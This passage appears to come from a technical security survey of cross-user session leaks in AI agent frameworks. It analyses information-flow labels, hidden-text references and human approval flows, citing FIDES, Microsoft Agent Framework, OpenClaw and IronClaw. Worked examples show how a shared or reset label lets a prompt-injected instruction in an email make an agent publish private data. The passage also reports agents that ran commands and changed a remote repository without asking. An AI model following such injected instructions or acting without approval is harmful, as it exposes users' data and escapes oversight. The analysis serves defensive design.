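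canardleteer, in *Cross-tenant / cross-user session bleed*, describes a similar episode from July 2026. The user was working on a Rust program on Linux, in English, when the agent moved on to a PHP project on a Mac and wrote a design document for it in Chinese. Cursor's first reply ruled out a leak and asked for the conversation identifier only in case the problem came back. The user asked how the company could know.

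The user then published the sequence of tool calls. The agent had been editing the right files, and in the next step it tried to read a file in the home directory of a Mac user called `pcy`. It hadn't searched the web, and the only text search that touched the foreign project came after the agent had named it. So the path probably didn't come from a tool. The remaining possible sources are the model and the text Cursor's servers sent to it, and the user could inspect neither. Cursor filed a ticket, and the thread ends with the user still asking for an update.

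The user thought a real-looking username and a coherent product story were unlikely to be pure invention. Cursor answered that models can generate such details, which is true, so specific details alone don't prove a leak. They do make a suspected leak easier to check, since an engineer with access to the logs can search other customers' sessions for an unusual string such as `chaowu-uniapp`.

*URGENT* (Uzonyi, 2026) describes an ordinary, non-malicious use of ChatGPT that produced what looked like another person's medical information. Bugcrowd, which handles OpenAI's bug reports, marked the first submission as not reproducible and a later one as a duplicate. OpenAI then reopened the case because a wider internal review had confirmed an underlying technical fault that occurred only in narrow conditions. It fixed the fault, gave the report the highest priority rating and paid $2,000.

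Even so, OpenAI did not confirm that the text was authentic or that it belonged to another user, and it has not published the cause. Uzonyi suggests a mix-up in a cache or in the search over uploaded files, but says both are guesses. The case suggests that someone with access to the logs should check any report of a stranger's data before it is closed. Trying to reproduce the problem is a poor substitute, because a fault that depends on what other users are doing, as GitHub's 2021 bug did, will rarely happen again on request.

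Foreign material can do harm even if the agent invented it rather than leaked it from another user. In both Cursor threads, the agent ran commands on the user's machine based on such material. Another participant in the second thread said that the agent had changed a remote code repository without asking. Requiring approval before such actions would help whether the material was leaked or invented.

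### The shared objects and the missing checks

The table leaves out the Claude Code and Cursor reports, since nobody has established that they were leaks.

| Case | Shared object | Missing check | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, March 2023 | Pool of Redis connections | Does this reply belong to the user who asked? | Patch to redis-py, and a comparison of returned data with the user |
| Asana's MCP server, May–June 2025 | Asana has not said | Asana has not said | Server offline for twelve days |
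| Agno, October 2025 | Session state during concurrent runs | Does this state belong to the session it is about to enter? | Version 2.2.2 |
| MCP TypeScript library, February 2026 | Transport or server object | Which client sent the message with this number? | Version 1.26.0, which raises an error on reuse |
| GitHub agent in awesome-llm-apps, March 2026 | Environment variables of the process | Did the current user supply this token? | None listed by MITRE |
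| ChatGPT, Uzonyi's report, 2026 | OpenAI has not said | OpenAI has not said | Fixed, without published details |
| Atlassian Rovo, September 2026 (attack) | Environment in which sessions run, by the finder's account | Does the caller own this session? | None confirmed by OffSeq in September |
| ChatGPT, Check Point's finding, September 2026 (attack) | Internal package service | May data from one account reach another through this service? | OpenAI closed the route |

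In the four accidental cases with a known cause, as in the web incidents, the software didn't check who owned the data. The program found data by position in a queue, by a message number that two clients could share, or by the name of an environment variable. Agno's advisory is less specific, but the flaw it describes had the same effect, because state was saved under an identifier that belonged to someone else. A developer can look for this pattern in code without knowing anything about language models.

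These cases can't be used to calculate a failure rate. An advisory describes what a fault makes possible, usually without saying how many servers had the risky setup or how many users were affected. OpenAI's 1.2% figure covers one group of subscribers over nine hours, and Asana gave a figure of 1,000 customers but no count of the requests that crossed between customers. The list also overrepresents companies that investigate and publish, so a vendor with no entry may have better software or may just have published less.

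In most of these cases, someone could read another user's data. The tokens in the sample program and the authentication context in mcp-handler are security state, but none of the cases involves an information-flow label or an approval that took effect in the wrong session. Such faults may be rarer because fewer products use labels. They are also much harder to notice. Bob may complain if he sees a chat title that isn't his, but if a label is missing from Alice's session, a tool call that should have failed looks like any other successful call.

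## What happens to information-flow labels when sessions share them?

An information-flow label is useful only if it describes the text the model has read. If two sessions share a label and then read different things, the label will usually be wrong for one of them. The check before a tool call still runs without raising an error, but it may wrongly block or permit the call. Which mistake it makes depends on the rules for combining labels, which are about fifty years old.

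### Labels that only become stricter

Recent work on agents, including *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026), traces the use of information-flow labels to a model that the computer scientist Dorothy Denning published in 1976. The model arranges labels in a lattice. The lattice has an order, written ⊑, and data may move only to an equal or stricter label. The join of two labels, written ⊔, is the least strict label that covers both. In the smallest useful lattice, public ⊑ secret, so a report that draws on a public page and a secret file is secret.

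Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, the paper behind FIDES, use two such orders at once. Confidentiality runs from public to secret, and integrity runs from trusted to untrusted. A label is a pair of values, and the join treats each half separately:

```
(i₁, c₁) ⊔ (i₂, c₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, c₁ ⊔ c₂)
```

Combining a trusted secret file with an untrusted public web page therefore gives (untrusted, secret), which is stricter than the label of either source. An attacker may have influenced the result, and outsiders must not see it. Some authors order integrity the other way round. *SPA* (2026), which describes a system for agents that persist across queries, puts trusted at the top and takes the lower of the two integrity values, which has the same effect.

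Applying the join precisely requires knowing which inputs affected which output, and nobody can yet determine this reliably for a language model. According to *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025), developers can currently only assume that a model's output carries the labels of all its inputs. This leads to label explosion, where every piece of data eventually has every label and the labels no longer distinguish anything. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) adds that developers must decide which parts of a model's context to label separately. A label that covers several users is about the coarsest choice they can make.

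Costa and colleagues accept the cautious assumption. Their basic agent keeps the conversation history `h` and a context label `ℓ`, and it updates both when a message `m` arrives:

```
h ← h + m
ℓ ← ℓ ⊔ label(m)
```

Whatever the model produces next gets the label `ℓ`. Before a tool runs, ordinary code checks two policies. An action with consequences may go ahead only if the call and its arguments are trusted. Under the confidentiality policy, data may go to a destination only if everyone who can read the destination may also read the data. This limits what a call can leak, but it doesn't stop a hidden instruction from triggering the call.

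With appropriate policies, FIDES stopped every prompt injection in AgentDojo, a benchmark of tasks and attacks for agents that use tools. With the policy checks switched off, practical attacks got through every design tested, including FIDES. The protection therefore depends on the policy checks, which need accurate labels.

In the paper's model, the history, the context label and the hidden variables form a single state. The agent receives this state at each step and returns it with any changes. Each conversation has one such state, and the model doesn't include a second user. The paper's guarantees therefore don't cover a server that combines Alice's history with a label from Bob's session.

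### The rules in Microsoft Agent Framework

Microsoft orders its three levels of confidentiality from public through private to user identity. When new content enters the conversation, the framework takes the stricter value on each axis:

```
integrity       = stricter of (context integrity, new content's integrity)
confidentiality = stricter of (context confidentiality, new content's confidentiality)
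```

A tool's developer can declare that the tool refuses an untrusted context (`accepts_untrusted`) and can set the highest confidentiality that it accepts (`max_allowed_confidentiality`). A call passes if

```
(integrity = trusted  or  the tool accepts an untrusted context)
and  confidentiality ≤ the tool's maximum
```

Suppose Alice's assistant has read a stranger's web page, which is untrusted and public, and an internal budget, which is trusted and private. Her context label is now (untrusted, private). The confidentiality check blocks a call to a tool that publishes notices, because that tool allows only public data. The integrity check blocks a call to a tool that changes payroll records, because that tool requires a trusted context. The assistant can still search internal files if the search tool's developer has allowed untrusted contexts and private data.

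The label can come from the individual item a tool returns, from a declaration on the tool or from the tool's inputs. If a developer sets up none of these, the framework applies a default. Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026), the post that launched FIDES on 20 May, said the framework treated an unlabelled tool as trusted and public. Microsoft's documentation now lists the default as untrusted and public, and describes this as failing closed.

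That is true only of integrity. If a developer forgets to label a tool that returns salaries, the salaries still count as public, and the agent can pass them to a tool that publishes to the web. A developer who handles private data can set a stricter default for confidentiality, but this blocks more calls.

FIDES also can't enforce its rules on some tools when an agent uses CodeAct, in which the model writes a small program that calls the tools. Version 1.21.0 added a warning about this in two packages, according to Releasebot.

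### One label for two users

Suppose the company assistant uses these rules but keeps one context label for the whole agent instance. This design is deliberately faulty and does not describe Microsoft's code. The `send_message` tool can take private data but cannot run in an untrusted context. Bob wants to tell a colleague that a meeting has moved.

| Event | Shared label | Label Bob's session should have |
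|---|---|---|
| The server starts | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| Alice's run reads a stranger's email | untrusted, private | trusted, public |
| Alice's run ends | untrusted, private | trusted, public |
| Bob's run starts, and the model requests `send_message` | untrusted, private: the check blocks the call | trusted, public: the check would permit the call |

Bob's session contains nothing that could justify the refusal. If the developer has the system ask for approval instead of refusing, Bob gets a question about text that isn't in his conversation, and he may well learn to approve such requests without thinking about them.

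A label shared in this way is still safe in one respect. If nothing ever resets it, it is the join of everything that all the sessions have read:

```
ℓ_shared = ℓ_Alice ⊔ ℓ_Bob ⊔ …    so    ℓ_Bob ⊑ ℓ_shared
```

The shared label is therefore at least as strict as each user's own. Under the tool rules, a stricter label never allows more calls, so any call that passes under the shared label would also have passed under Bob's. The fault can block legitimate calls, but it can't let a forbidden one through as long as all of a session's requests reach the same instance and the server doesn't restart in between.

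The cost grows quickly with the number of users. Suppose that 5% of sessions read untrusted content, independently of each other. After 50 sessions, the probability that the shared label is untrusted is

```
1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.92
```

After 14 sessions, the assistant is more likely than not to refuse every message anyone tries to send. Users would complain, and a developer under pressure might raise the tools' limits, switch off enforcement or reset the label at the start of each run.

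Resetting the label causes the more serious failure. In the next example, the assistant also has a `post_notice` tool that publishes to the company's website. The tool runs only when the context is trusted and the data is public.

| Event | Shared label | Label Alice's session should have |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's run starts and resets the label | trusted, public | trusted, public |
| Alice's run reads an email with a hidden instruction | untrusted, private | untrusted, private |
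| Alice's run calls the model and waits | untrusted, private | untrusted, private |
| Bob's run starts and resets the label | trusted, public | untrusted, private |
| The model follows the instruction and requests `post_notice` with the text of Alice's mail | trusted, public: the check permits the call | untrusted, private: the check would block the call |

Either of two independent rules would have stopped this call, but the reset disabled both, so having two axes does not protect against a lost label. An attacker with their own account could also improve the odds by starting many short runs while Alice's assistant is reading the attacker's email.

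The audit log may not help afterward, because it records only the calls that FIDES blocked or held. Somebody could find Bob's message there and work out why it was blocked, but the published mail would be missing because the check permitted it.

Resetting a label is correct only when the text that raised it has left the conversation. Microsoft is considering label decay that accounts for compaction, the shortening of old history to save space. But if the framework replaces Alice's mail with a summary, the summary comes from untrusted text, so under the ordinary rule it should keep the mail's label.

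Other frameworks allow the same mistake. In *Built llmsessioncontract on AgentMiddleware*, a thread on the forum of the LangChain agent framework, a developer presents an add-on that enforces the order of tool calls. A reply warns that concurrent runs would race if they shared one instance of the add-on, because it keeps its current position in a field. The field would also lose its value when a run resumes after a pause for approval. Creating a new instance for each run prevents the race, but the position would still be lost after a pause, so the reply also recommends storing it in the state that the framework saves.

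#### Less obvious effects of a shared label

FIDES can keep untrusted text away from the main model, so the context label rises less often. In the paper's algorithm, the agent hides a tool result only if the result's label is stricter than the current context label. If something Alice read has already made a shared context label untrusted, the label on Bob's untrusted mail is no stricter, so the agent would show that mail to the main model in full. Microsoft describes its own setting as hiding every untrusted tool result, so this effect may be specific to the paper's version.

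A shared label can also leak a small amount of information about other users' activity. Costa and colleagues prove a property called explicit secrecy, which rules out direct flows of secret data but not inferences from the agent's choice of tools. With a shared label, Bob could try to post a harmless public notice every few minutes. He would learn from the first refusal that some colleague had just read something private or untrusted, which nobody authorised him to know.

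### "Private" does not say whose

Giving each session its own label fixes the problems in both tables, but the labels still don't identify whose data is private. Suppose a fault elsewhere, such as a cache that mixes up users, puts Alice's performance review into Bob's session with its correct label, (trusted, private). Bob asks the assistant to save a summary of his documents in the team folder, using a tool whose maximum is "private". The check permits the call because the review's label doesn't exceed that maximum, so content from Alice's review ends up in the team folder.

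Even the strictest level, "user identity", doesn't keep users' data separate. Microsoft advises developers to set it as the maximum only for tools explicitly scoped to a user. Since no label is stricter, such a tool accepts data with any label, so one that writes to Bob's profile would accept Alice's credentials.

Information can reach Bob even more directly, through the agent's answer to him. Costa and colleagues treat responses to the user as harmless and run the check only before tool calls, although they note that a developer can check earlier where this is inappropriate. It probably is inappropriate on a server with many users. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) treats the channel to the user as a labelled destination like any other. But in its example, a chat for logged-in members of an organisation gets the label "internal", which again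 fails to separate Alice from her colleague Bob.

#### Labels that list readers

The FIDES paper describes a richer kind of label that does separate them. The label is the set of people who may read the data, and the join is the intersection of the sets, because text that draws on two documents may go only to people who could read both. For data with reader set `S` and a destination that the people in `R` can read, the rules are

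```
S₁ ⊔ S₂ = S₁ ∩ S₂
send only if every member of R is in S
```

Microsoft's *Information-flow control* gives an example. Alex asks an agent to deal with unanswered mail. Priya has sent Alex a preview of the quarterly sales, and Marco, who isn't allowed to see the figures yet, has written to ask about them. Once the agent has read both emails, its reply has the label

```
{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}
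```

so the agent can't send it to Marco on its own. If Priya had copied Marco in, the intersection would have been {Alex, Marco} and the reply could have gone out. A flat "private" label can't distinguish these cases.

The two-level scheme simplifies reader sets. *Flowsh* (2026), which applies information-flow control to a command shell for agents, uses one symbol for data that everyone may read and another for data with any smaller set of readers. The reader sets {Alice} and {Bob} therefore get the same label, which doesn't identify the owner.

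Reader sets also allow a simple test that flat labels don't. Bob may read everything that legitimately enters his session, so he should be in every reader set there and therefore in their intersection, the context label. If Alice's review, labeled {Alice, her manager}, gets in, the context label no longer includes Bob, and the server can stop the run before any tool call or answer. The cause may be innocent, for example if Bob has just lost access to a document, but stopping is still reasonable.

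If Alice and Bob shared one context label made of reader sets, the label would permit almost no readers once each of them had read something personal, and the assistant would refuse nearly everything. A shared label would therefore still be unworkable with reader sets, but the fault would show up within a few requests instead of after fourteen sessions.

An example policy in Microsoft's post shows how a developer could still miss a leak. Before the agent posts to a chat channel, the policy fetches the channel's current members and compares them with the message's permitted readers. But if the context is trusted, the policy allows the post no matter who is in the channel. The reasoning is that no attacker can have influenced a trusted context, so a decision to share more widely must be intentional.

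Alice's review is a trusted internal document. If it reached Bob's session by mistake, the context would remain trusted and the policy would let the agent post the review to the channel, even though Bob can't have intended to share something he didn't know was there. Checking first that Bob is in the context label's reader set would prevent this.

#### Labels that name an owner

The decentralized label model, which Andrew Myers and Barbara Liskov introduced in 1997, adds rules for who may change a set of readers. Each owner of the data lists the readers they permit and can loosen only their own list. A reader needs permission from every owner. If the assistant combines Alice's review with Bob's notes, Bob can release his part but not Alice's.

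*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) describes FlowSeal, a defence for personal agents that uses a similar idea. FlowSeal registers each sensitive record with its owner and the people authorised to receive it. A summary of two records needs authorisation for both. Code outside the model intercepts every attempt to write or share. If the destination isn't authorised, a separate language model compares the protected records with the proposed text and answers only "safe" or "blocked". If it finds protected content, the agent must ask the owner for permission.

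In FlowSeal's tests, outsiders tried to trick an agent into revealing someone's data, for instance by asking it to fill in its part of a shared document. FlowSeal let through at most 3.3% of the sensitive items, and the agent completed 72.4% of benign tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best alternative. The experiments involve only one person's data, so they don't test whether two users' sessions stay separate on a shared server. FlowSeal's guarantee also fails whenever the separate model wrongly outputs "safe".

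*Agent libOS* (2026) comes closer to Alice and Bob's situation. Its labels include tenant and principal identities as well as levels of sensitivity and trust, and each destination lists the tenants and principals whose data it accepts. The system combines identities cautiously and never drops a label just because the model seems not to have used the labeled text. A tool for Bob's profile could therefore list only Bob and refuse Alice's credentials.

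Owner labels are more work than three fixed levels because the server needs a reliable identity for every user and has to look up the members of groups, which change. Where customers never need to share data, separating them may be simpler. *Language-Based Agent Control* (Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova, 2026) gives "data from customer A should never be sent to customer B" as an example of a rule that common sandboxes struggle to enforce. It also describes a policy that starts one sub-agent per customer, with access to only that customer's data. A sub-agent that can't reach customer A's data can't put it in a message to customer B. Colleagues who work on the same documents need a more complex rule, because some data has to pass between them.

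### Hidden text and the references to it

The variable store raises the same question of ownership. It holds each hidden text and gives the main model only a name for it. Just before a tool runs, the agent replaces the name with the stored text. In the FIDES paper, these names combine the tool, a counter and a field, such as `#read_emails_0`.

These names are unambiguous within one conversation, where the paper's design keeps its variables. In a store shared between conversations, they collide. Alice's assistant stores her mail as `#read_emails_0`, then Bob's assistant stores his under the same name. When Alice's assistant sends `#read_emails_0` to her manager, it sends Bob's mail. This resembles the collision in the MCP TypeScript library, where two clients used the same message number.

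Hiding the text makes this kind of error harder to see. The main model read only the name, so the transcript of Alice's session looks correct, and her manager may be the first person to notice a problem.

Microsoft's references have the form `var_abc123`. If the identifier is long and random, two sessions are very unlikely to create the same one by accident. But that doesn't stop Bob's session from using a reference that Alice's session created. The reference might reach his session through a shared document, a log or a stored memory, and a hidden instruction can lead the model to use it. If the store returns the text to anyone who supplies the reference, the reference works like GitHub's session cookie.

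The server should therefore treat the reference as untrusted input and take everything else in the lookup from the authenticated request:

```
(tenant, principal, session)  from the request
reference                     from the model
→ stored text and its original label, or a refusal
```

Each part of the binding prevents a different error.

| The reference must be bound to | What could happen otherwise |
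|---|---|
| The session | Bob's session opens Alice's mail |
| The principal | Someone who continues Alice's conversation by sending its identifier also gets her hidden text |
| The original label | Untrusted text comes back from the store as trusted |
| The exact stored text | Another write changes the text after the check and before the tool runs |

The store should also last as long as the session. If a server restart erases the store but not the history, old messages will refer to text that no longer exists. The server should refuse any call that uses such a reference, but if names come from a counter, it might find new text under the old name and use that instead.

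The server has to apply the same lookup to calls to the quarantined model, a separate model without tools that reads hidden text. In Microsoft's framework, the main model can call it with a question and a list of variable identifiers. If an identifier in a call from Bob's session pointed to Alice's mail, the quarantined model would summarise the mail, and the framework would store the summary as a new variable. If the server then assigned that variable to Bob's session, later ownership checks would pass even though the data came from Alice's mail. The server therefore has to check the original identifiers, and the summary should keep the reader restrictions of its sources.

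### What Microsoft changed

FIDES first shipped in version 1.3.0 of the framework's core Python package. In its launch post, Microsoft describes the context label as covering everything the model has read "so far in this run". In a later account of the design, Microsoft says that middleware, code that runs before and after each tool call, updates "the global context label". Microsoft doesn't name the object that held the label in either document.

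The distinction matters because all of an agent's sessions use the same `SecureAgentConfig`. The faults in the two tables could have occurred if the label was an ordinary field on that object, but not if it was in the `AgentSession`. Microsoft's descriptions fit either arrangement, so they don't show that users of the first release ever shared a label.

Microsoft made several fixes to FIDES that autumn. The release notes copied by Releasebot describe each fix in a line or less, which is enough to identify the kind of problem but not its extent.

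Version 1.22.0, released on 15 October 2026, isolates "standalone FIDES session state" (#9367). The entry is listed among fixes for AG-UI and DevUI, two packages that connect agents to user interfaces. FIDES's parts are also available as separate classes for advanced setups, so "standalone" may mean using them without `SecureAgentConfig`, but the entry doesn't define the term. The fix suggests that some configuration had kept state at too broad a scope. The entry doesn't specify whether this involved labels, hidden text or both, and it reports no case in which one user's state affected another's session.

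A quarantine client is the connection to the model that reads hidden text. Version 1.24.0, released on 30 October, ties each one to the configuration that owns it (#9445). Microsoft's example calls `quarantined_llm` with a question and variable identifiers but no client, so the function has to find the right client some other way.

If one process runs agents for two tenants, a process-wide setting could be wrong for one of them. Hidden text from that tenant might then go to a model under the other tenant's account, perhaps in a different region or with different retention rules. The release notes don't report such a case, but the repair would prevent it. Sessions with the same configuration can still share a client, as long as it holds no user's identity or conversation.

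Version 1.25.0, which Releasebot dates to 7 November, makes FIDES fail closed when a tool's policy is invalid (#9875). For example, if a developer misspells the highest permitted confidentiality level, the safe response is to refuse the call instead of ignoring the limit.

The same change makes FIDES fail closed on "changed invocation authority". The note doesn't define this term, but it probably refers to a call whose permissions have changed between the check and the execution. An agent may wait between these steps, as it does in the second table, so a decision that was correct for Alice's call may be wrong by the time the tool runs. Refusing the call means it has to be retried, whereas running it would mean relying on a decision about different circumstances.

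Version 1.25.0 also replaces a reference with the hidden text only after the policy check approves the call. The check doesn't need the text if the store keeps the label beside it. A blocked call therefore never takes the text out of the store, which avoids the risk of copying it into an error message or a log.

Change #9876, released in version 1.26.0 on 13 November, authenticates "session-owned hidden placeholders". This appears to bind each reference to its session, although it is unclear from the note what else the framework binds the reference to. The same change lets an application label messages from context providers, such as stored memories, and makes FIDES handle replayed history more conservatively when it arrives without a label.

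These changes address which session, configuration or call a piece of FIDES state belongs to, but they don't add an owner to the labels. Microsoft's documentation still lists public, private and user identity as the confidentiality levels, so even on the newest version, a developer whose users have their own private data needs a separate ownership check.

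## How can an approval take effect in the wrong session?

When FIDES asks a person to approve a call that a label forbids, the person's approval overrides the label. If that approval is applied to the wrong call, the call can go through even though every session has its own accurate label.

An approval is easier to misdirect than a label because the server sends the question during one web request and receives the answer in another, possibly hours later and from a different device. The answer may contain little more than an identifier and a "yes", which the server must use to find the call being approved.

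### From the held call to the executed one

Suppose Alice's assistant tries to send `budget.xlsx` to a supplier, and company policy requires approval for sending files, so the program must first hold the call. OpenAI's *Human-in-the-loop*, a guide to the company's TypeScript library for building agents, explains that a developer can mark a tool as always needing approval or supply a function that decides from the arguments. The library pauses the run if a call needs approval and has no stored decision. A server that kept everyone's decisions in one place might use Bob's decision instead of asking Alice.

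The program then stores the call, and it should finish doing so before anyone can answer. In *Multi-surface operator approvals*, a design document for the agent OpenClaw, the central server process, called the Gateway, writes each approval to a database before announcing it, so a record exists even if someone answers very quickly.

The server then has to show the question to a reviewer. If it showed Alice's question to Bob, he would learn the file name and the recipient even if he never answered. OpenClaw's design gives reviewers a cleaned-up description and keeps the executable version of the call in the server's memory. When a sub-agent requests approval, the sessions above it also receive the notice, but receiving it doesn't give anyone the right to answer.

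The right to review an approval needs a separate check. In OpenClaw's design, every approval has a web address, but a person who opens it must still log in and have permission to review that particular approval. Anyone else gets the same "not found" response as for an approval that doesn't exist.

The server now matches the answer to the stored call. TanStack's *Approval Flow Processing Architecture* describes another TypeScript library, which gives each question its own identifier because tool calls in different messages can have similar ones. A newer version also saves the link between the question and the call before sending the question, if the developer has set up storage.

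Finally, the server should run the stored call in Alice's session with her rights. Even at this stage, saving and reloading a paused run can break the link between the approval and the call. Bedi (2026), in *HITL confirmations propagate to tool execution on deserialization*, announces a fix in Agno 2.8.7 that makes an approval apply to the right tool after a reload. It is unclear from the announcement whether older versions ran the wrong tool or just failed to run the approved one.

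### One "yes" and two requests

The following server code matches answers too loosely. Each session numbers its own requests, but all sessions put them in one store.

```
pending = {}                          # one store for the whole server

def hold(session, call):
    session.count += 1                # every session counts 1, 2, 3 ...
    pending[session.count] = (session, call)
    return session.count              # the user's screen sends this back

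def answer(number, yes):
    session, call = pending.pop(number)
    if yes: session.run(call)
```

| Event | `pending[1]` |
|---|---|
| Bob's assistant asks to book a meeting room | Bob's booking |
| Alice's assistant asks to send `budget.xlsx` | Alice's file |
| Bob's screen still shows the booking, and he answers "yes" to request 1 | Empty: the server sends Alice's file |
| Alice answers "no" to request 1 | Empty: the server finds nothing to refuse |

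Bob approved only the room booking he saw on his screen, but the server used Alice's rights to send the file. Her refusal came too late, and the room was never booked. A log that recorded only request numbers and answers would show a "yes" to request 1, which would look like proper consent.

Numbering all requests on the server in one sequence would keep these two requests from colliding, but a user whose own request was number 41 could guess that number 42 existed and approve it. Long random identifiers prevent guessing, as long as nothing shortens them. Some chat services limit how much data a button can carry, so OpenClaw's design gives those buttons a fixed-length reference and forbids matching on part of an identifier. Version 1.26.0 of Microsoft's .NET framework rejects duplicate approval request identifiers (#9542), according to the release notes on Releasebot.

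A random identifier can still leak, just as a reference to hidden text can. The server should therefore use the identifier only to find the record, then check the record before releasing anything.

### What an approval should record

| Field | Error it prevents |
|---|---|
| Principal | Bob answers Alice's question |
| Session | Alice's "yes" in one conversation releases a call in another |
| Exact tool and arguments | The recipient changes after Alice has agreed |
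| Policy version | An old "yes" releases a call that the company has since forbidden |
| Expiry | Somebody answers a forgotten question from last week |
| Single use | A double click sends the file twice |

The person who may approve a request can be different from the person who made it. If a manager has to approve Alice's payments, the record needs both names. OpenClaw's design lets trusted code list the devices that may review a request, and the requesting device can't approve it unless it is on that list.

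The server should run the arguments it stored, not a copy that the browser returns with the answer. This is harder when users can edit the arguments while approving. Microsoft's *agent-framework-ag-ui 1.8.1* (2026), the notes for a package that connects agents to web pages, describes a field called `editedArgs` that completely replaces the original arguments. The edited call is then the one Alice approved. The server should check it against the policy again, because a new recipient can make a permitted message forbidden.

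HTTP headers can carry the caller's identity, so they are also part of what the user approved. Version 1.24.0 of the .NET framework binds the headers of an MCP call to the approved invocation (#8834).

Policies can change while an approval is pending. If approvals may take a long time, OpenAI recommends storing a version number with the paused run and resuming it with the matching version of the code. This keeps the saved data readable, but the old code may also contain old approval rules. If the company banned sending files to suppliers after the run paused, the server should detect that the stored policy version is out of date and refuse the call.

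An unanswered approval request should never count as consent. OpenClaw's design treats every timeout as a refusal, although the software that existed when the design was written had settings that could turn a timeout into permission. Restarting the Gateway also cancels all pending approvals, because the details needed to run the calls were only in memory. Microsoft's .NET framework now automatically rejects approval requests that never receive a response (#9152).

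### Between the check and the call

A server can check every field correctly and still run the wrong call if something changes between the check and the execution. In the example above, suppose the server confirms that request 1 belongs to Bob, then waits for a reply from a policy service. If Alice's request replaces his during the wait, the server runs her call based on its check of his. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use fault.

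zmanian (2026), in *fix(agent): eliminate TOCTOU race in approval thread resolution*, describes a fault of this type in IronClaw, an agent written in Rust. IronClaw's sessions contain threads, each with at most one pending approval. To process one answer, the old code locked the session four separate times, and other operations could change the session in between.

The code removed the pending approval from the thread and released the lock before comparing the request identifiers. If they didn't match, it took the lock again and put the approval back. Suppose an old browser tab sends an outdated answer just as Alice approves the current request on her phone. If her answer arrives while the pending approval is out of the thread, the program finds nothing pending and ignores her answer as stale.

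A similar gap existed when a user chose "always". The program held one lock while it recorded the standing approval and another while it marked the thread as running. If the thread disappeared between the two steps, the session could keep a standing approval for a tool whose original call never ran.

The repair, pull request 1543, does all of this under a single lock. The lock covers one session, so the fault could mix up Alice's own answers, but not mix them with Bob's. The repaired code still compares request identifiers only if the answer includes one, so an answer without an identifier applies to whatever is pending in the thread, even if Alice meant it for an earlier question.

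The two new tests offer limited protection against the fault returning, because they repeat the correct sequence of steps on a session object without calling the repaired function or running two answers at once. zmanian closed the pull request on 23 March 2026 without merging it, because another one (#1591) combined this repair with better error handling.

A lock in memory works only within one process. OpenClaw's design uses a conditional database update, which works for any number of processes that share the database. In simplified form, it is

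```
UPDATE approvals SET status = 'allowed'
WHERE id = ? AND status = 'pending' AND expires_at > now
```

The database checks the conditions and changes the record in one step. If two people answer at the same moment, only one update succeeds, and the other person receives the recorded decision. Another conditional update marks a one-time approval as used, so a repeated request can't run the command again.

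Careless protection against overlapping operations can also lose approvals. TanStack describes a case in which a user approves tool A, and the program then continues and asks about tool B. The user approves B before that round finishes. A flag meant to prevent two rounds from running at once suppresses the check for B's answer, and nothing triggers the check again. The library now records that it skipped a check and runs it afterward.

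### How far "always allow" reaches

A standing approval applies to future calls, so it can't be tied to one stored call. Which calls it covers depends on the details the program compares when a later call arrives.

RunAgents (2026), a platform for company agents, lets people approve an action once, for the current run, or for a limited time. Microsoft's *Agent Harness* (2026), a post about building a personal finance assistant, describes standing approvals that cover either every call to a tool or only calls with the same arguments.

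| Option | Later calls that skip the question | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| RunAgents, once | None | One blocked action |
| RunAgents, this run | Matching actions | The run |
| RunAgents, limited time | Calls with the same user, agent and tool | A short period |
| OpenAI, `alwaysApprove` | Calls to the same tool | The run, even after saving and reloading |
| Microsoft, any arguments | Calls to the same tool | The session |
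| Microsoft, same arguments | Identical calls | The session |
| IronClaw, "always" | Calls to the same tool | The session |

The limited-time option has no stated session limit. If Alice approves sending files in one conversation, the approval may also cover another conversation in which her assistant has read a malicious email. Both conversations belong to Alice, so checking the principal wouldn't prevent this.

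OpenAI's library stores standing approvals in the saved state of the run. The approvals therefore survive an overnight pause, but anyone who resumes the saved state also gets them. The library can combine a saved run with a new context object, which holds the application's data for the run. By default, it merges the saved approvals into the new context. If a server loaded Alice's saved run by mistake and supplied Bob's context, the run could have Bob's identity and Alice's approvals.

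OpenAI's example program saves its state in a file called `result.json`, which works for one person at a terminal. If a developer copied the example to a server, Bob's paused run could overwrite Alice's. Alice would then answer the question from her own run, and the program would resume Bob's run with her answer. A separate record for each session, with an ownership check before loading, would prevent both errors.

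Microsoft keeps standing approvals in the session, so a new session starts without them. But when a user saves a session, the exported file includes them. If Alice gave Bob such a file to show him a useful conversation, he would import her "always approve" choices with it.

Microsoft's post also shows approval rules that a developer sets for all users, such as approving any trade under $1,000. The shared agent instance can safely hold these rules because they depend only on the proposed call. A rule with a daily limit would also depend on the total of earlier trades. If the rule stored that total in one of its own fields, Alice's purchases would count against Bob's limit.

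The scope of a standing approval may also be unclear. When a user of Microsoft's GitHub Copilot integration approved a web address "for the session" without naming a domain, the software used to apply the approval to the whole host. Since version 1.25.0 of the Python framework, it has applied the approval to one visit only (#10149).

### Tying approvals to callers in Microsoft's framework

Microsoft's hosting package runs agents as a service for many users. In June 2026, the developer eavanvalkenburg proposed storing an isolation key with each approval for an MCP tool (*Python*, #6594). The key identifies the hosted session, and the server would refuse an answer from a session with a different key.

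If the server built a key by joining the user and session IDs with a colon, user `a:b` in session `c` and user `a` in session `b:c` would both get the key `a:b:c`. The proposed code avoids this by keeping the IDs separate in a structured format.

The original proposal also had a strict mode that refused approvals when the server couldn't determine an identity. Automated reviewers objected that this broke approvals for developers who ran a plain agent on their own machines, where no identity existed. The tests had missed the problem because they always supplied a fake identity. eavanvalkenburg removed the strict check for approvals and added a test without an identity. In the revised version, the server records the identity, or that there was none, and refuses an answer only if the identity at that point doesn't match the record.

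Local use therefore works again, but the protection now depends on receiving an identity. If a misconfigured shared service received no identity, Alice's and Bob's sessions would both have the value "none", and Bob's answer could match Alice's request. A strict mode only for shared services would have failed closed there.

The reviewers also found that the server looked up the identity twice during one workflow request, once for the approval and once for the saved workflow. If the lookup was unreliable, it could return a different identity each time.

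The pull request entered the merge queue on 18 June but was removed the same day because of a conflict with the main branch. It is unclear whether Microsoft merged it later. In October, version 1.20.0 redesigned the hosting package around agents created for each request, so any similar protection may now take a different form.

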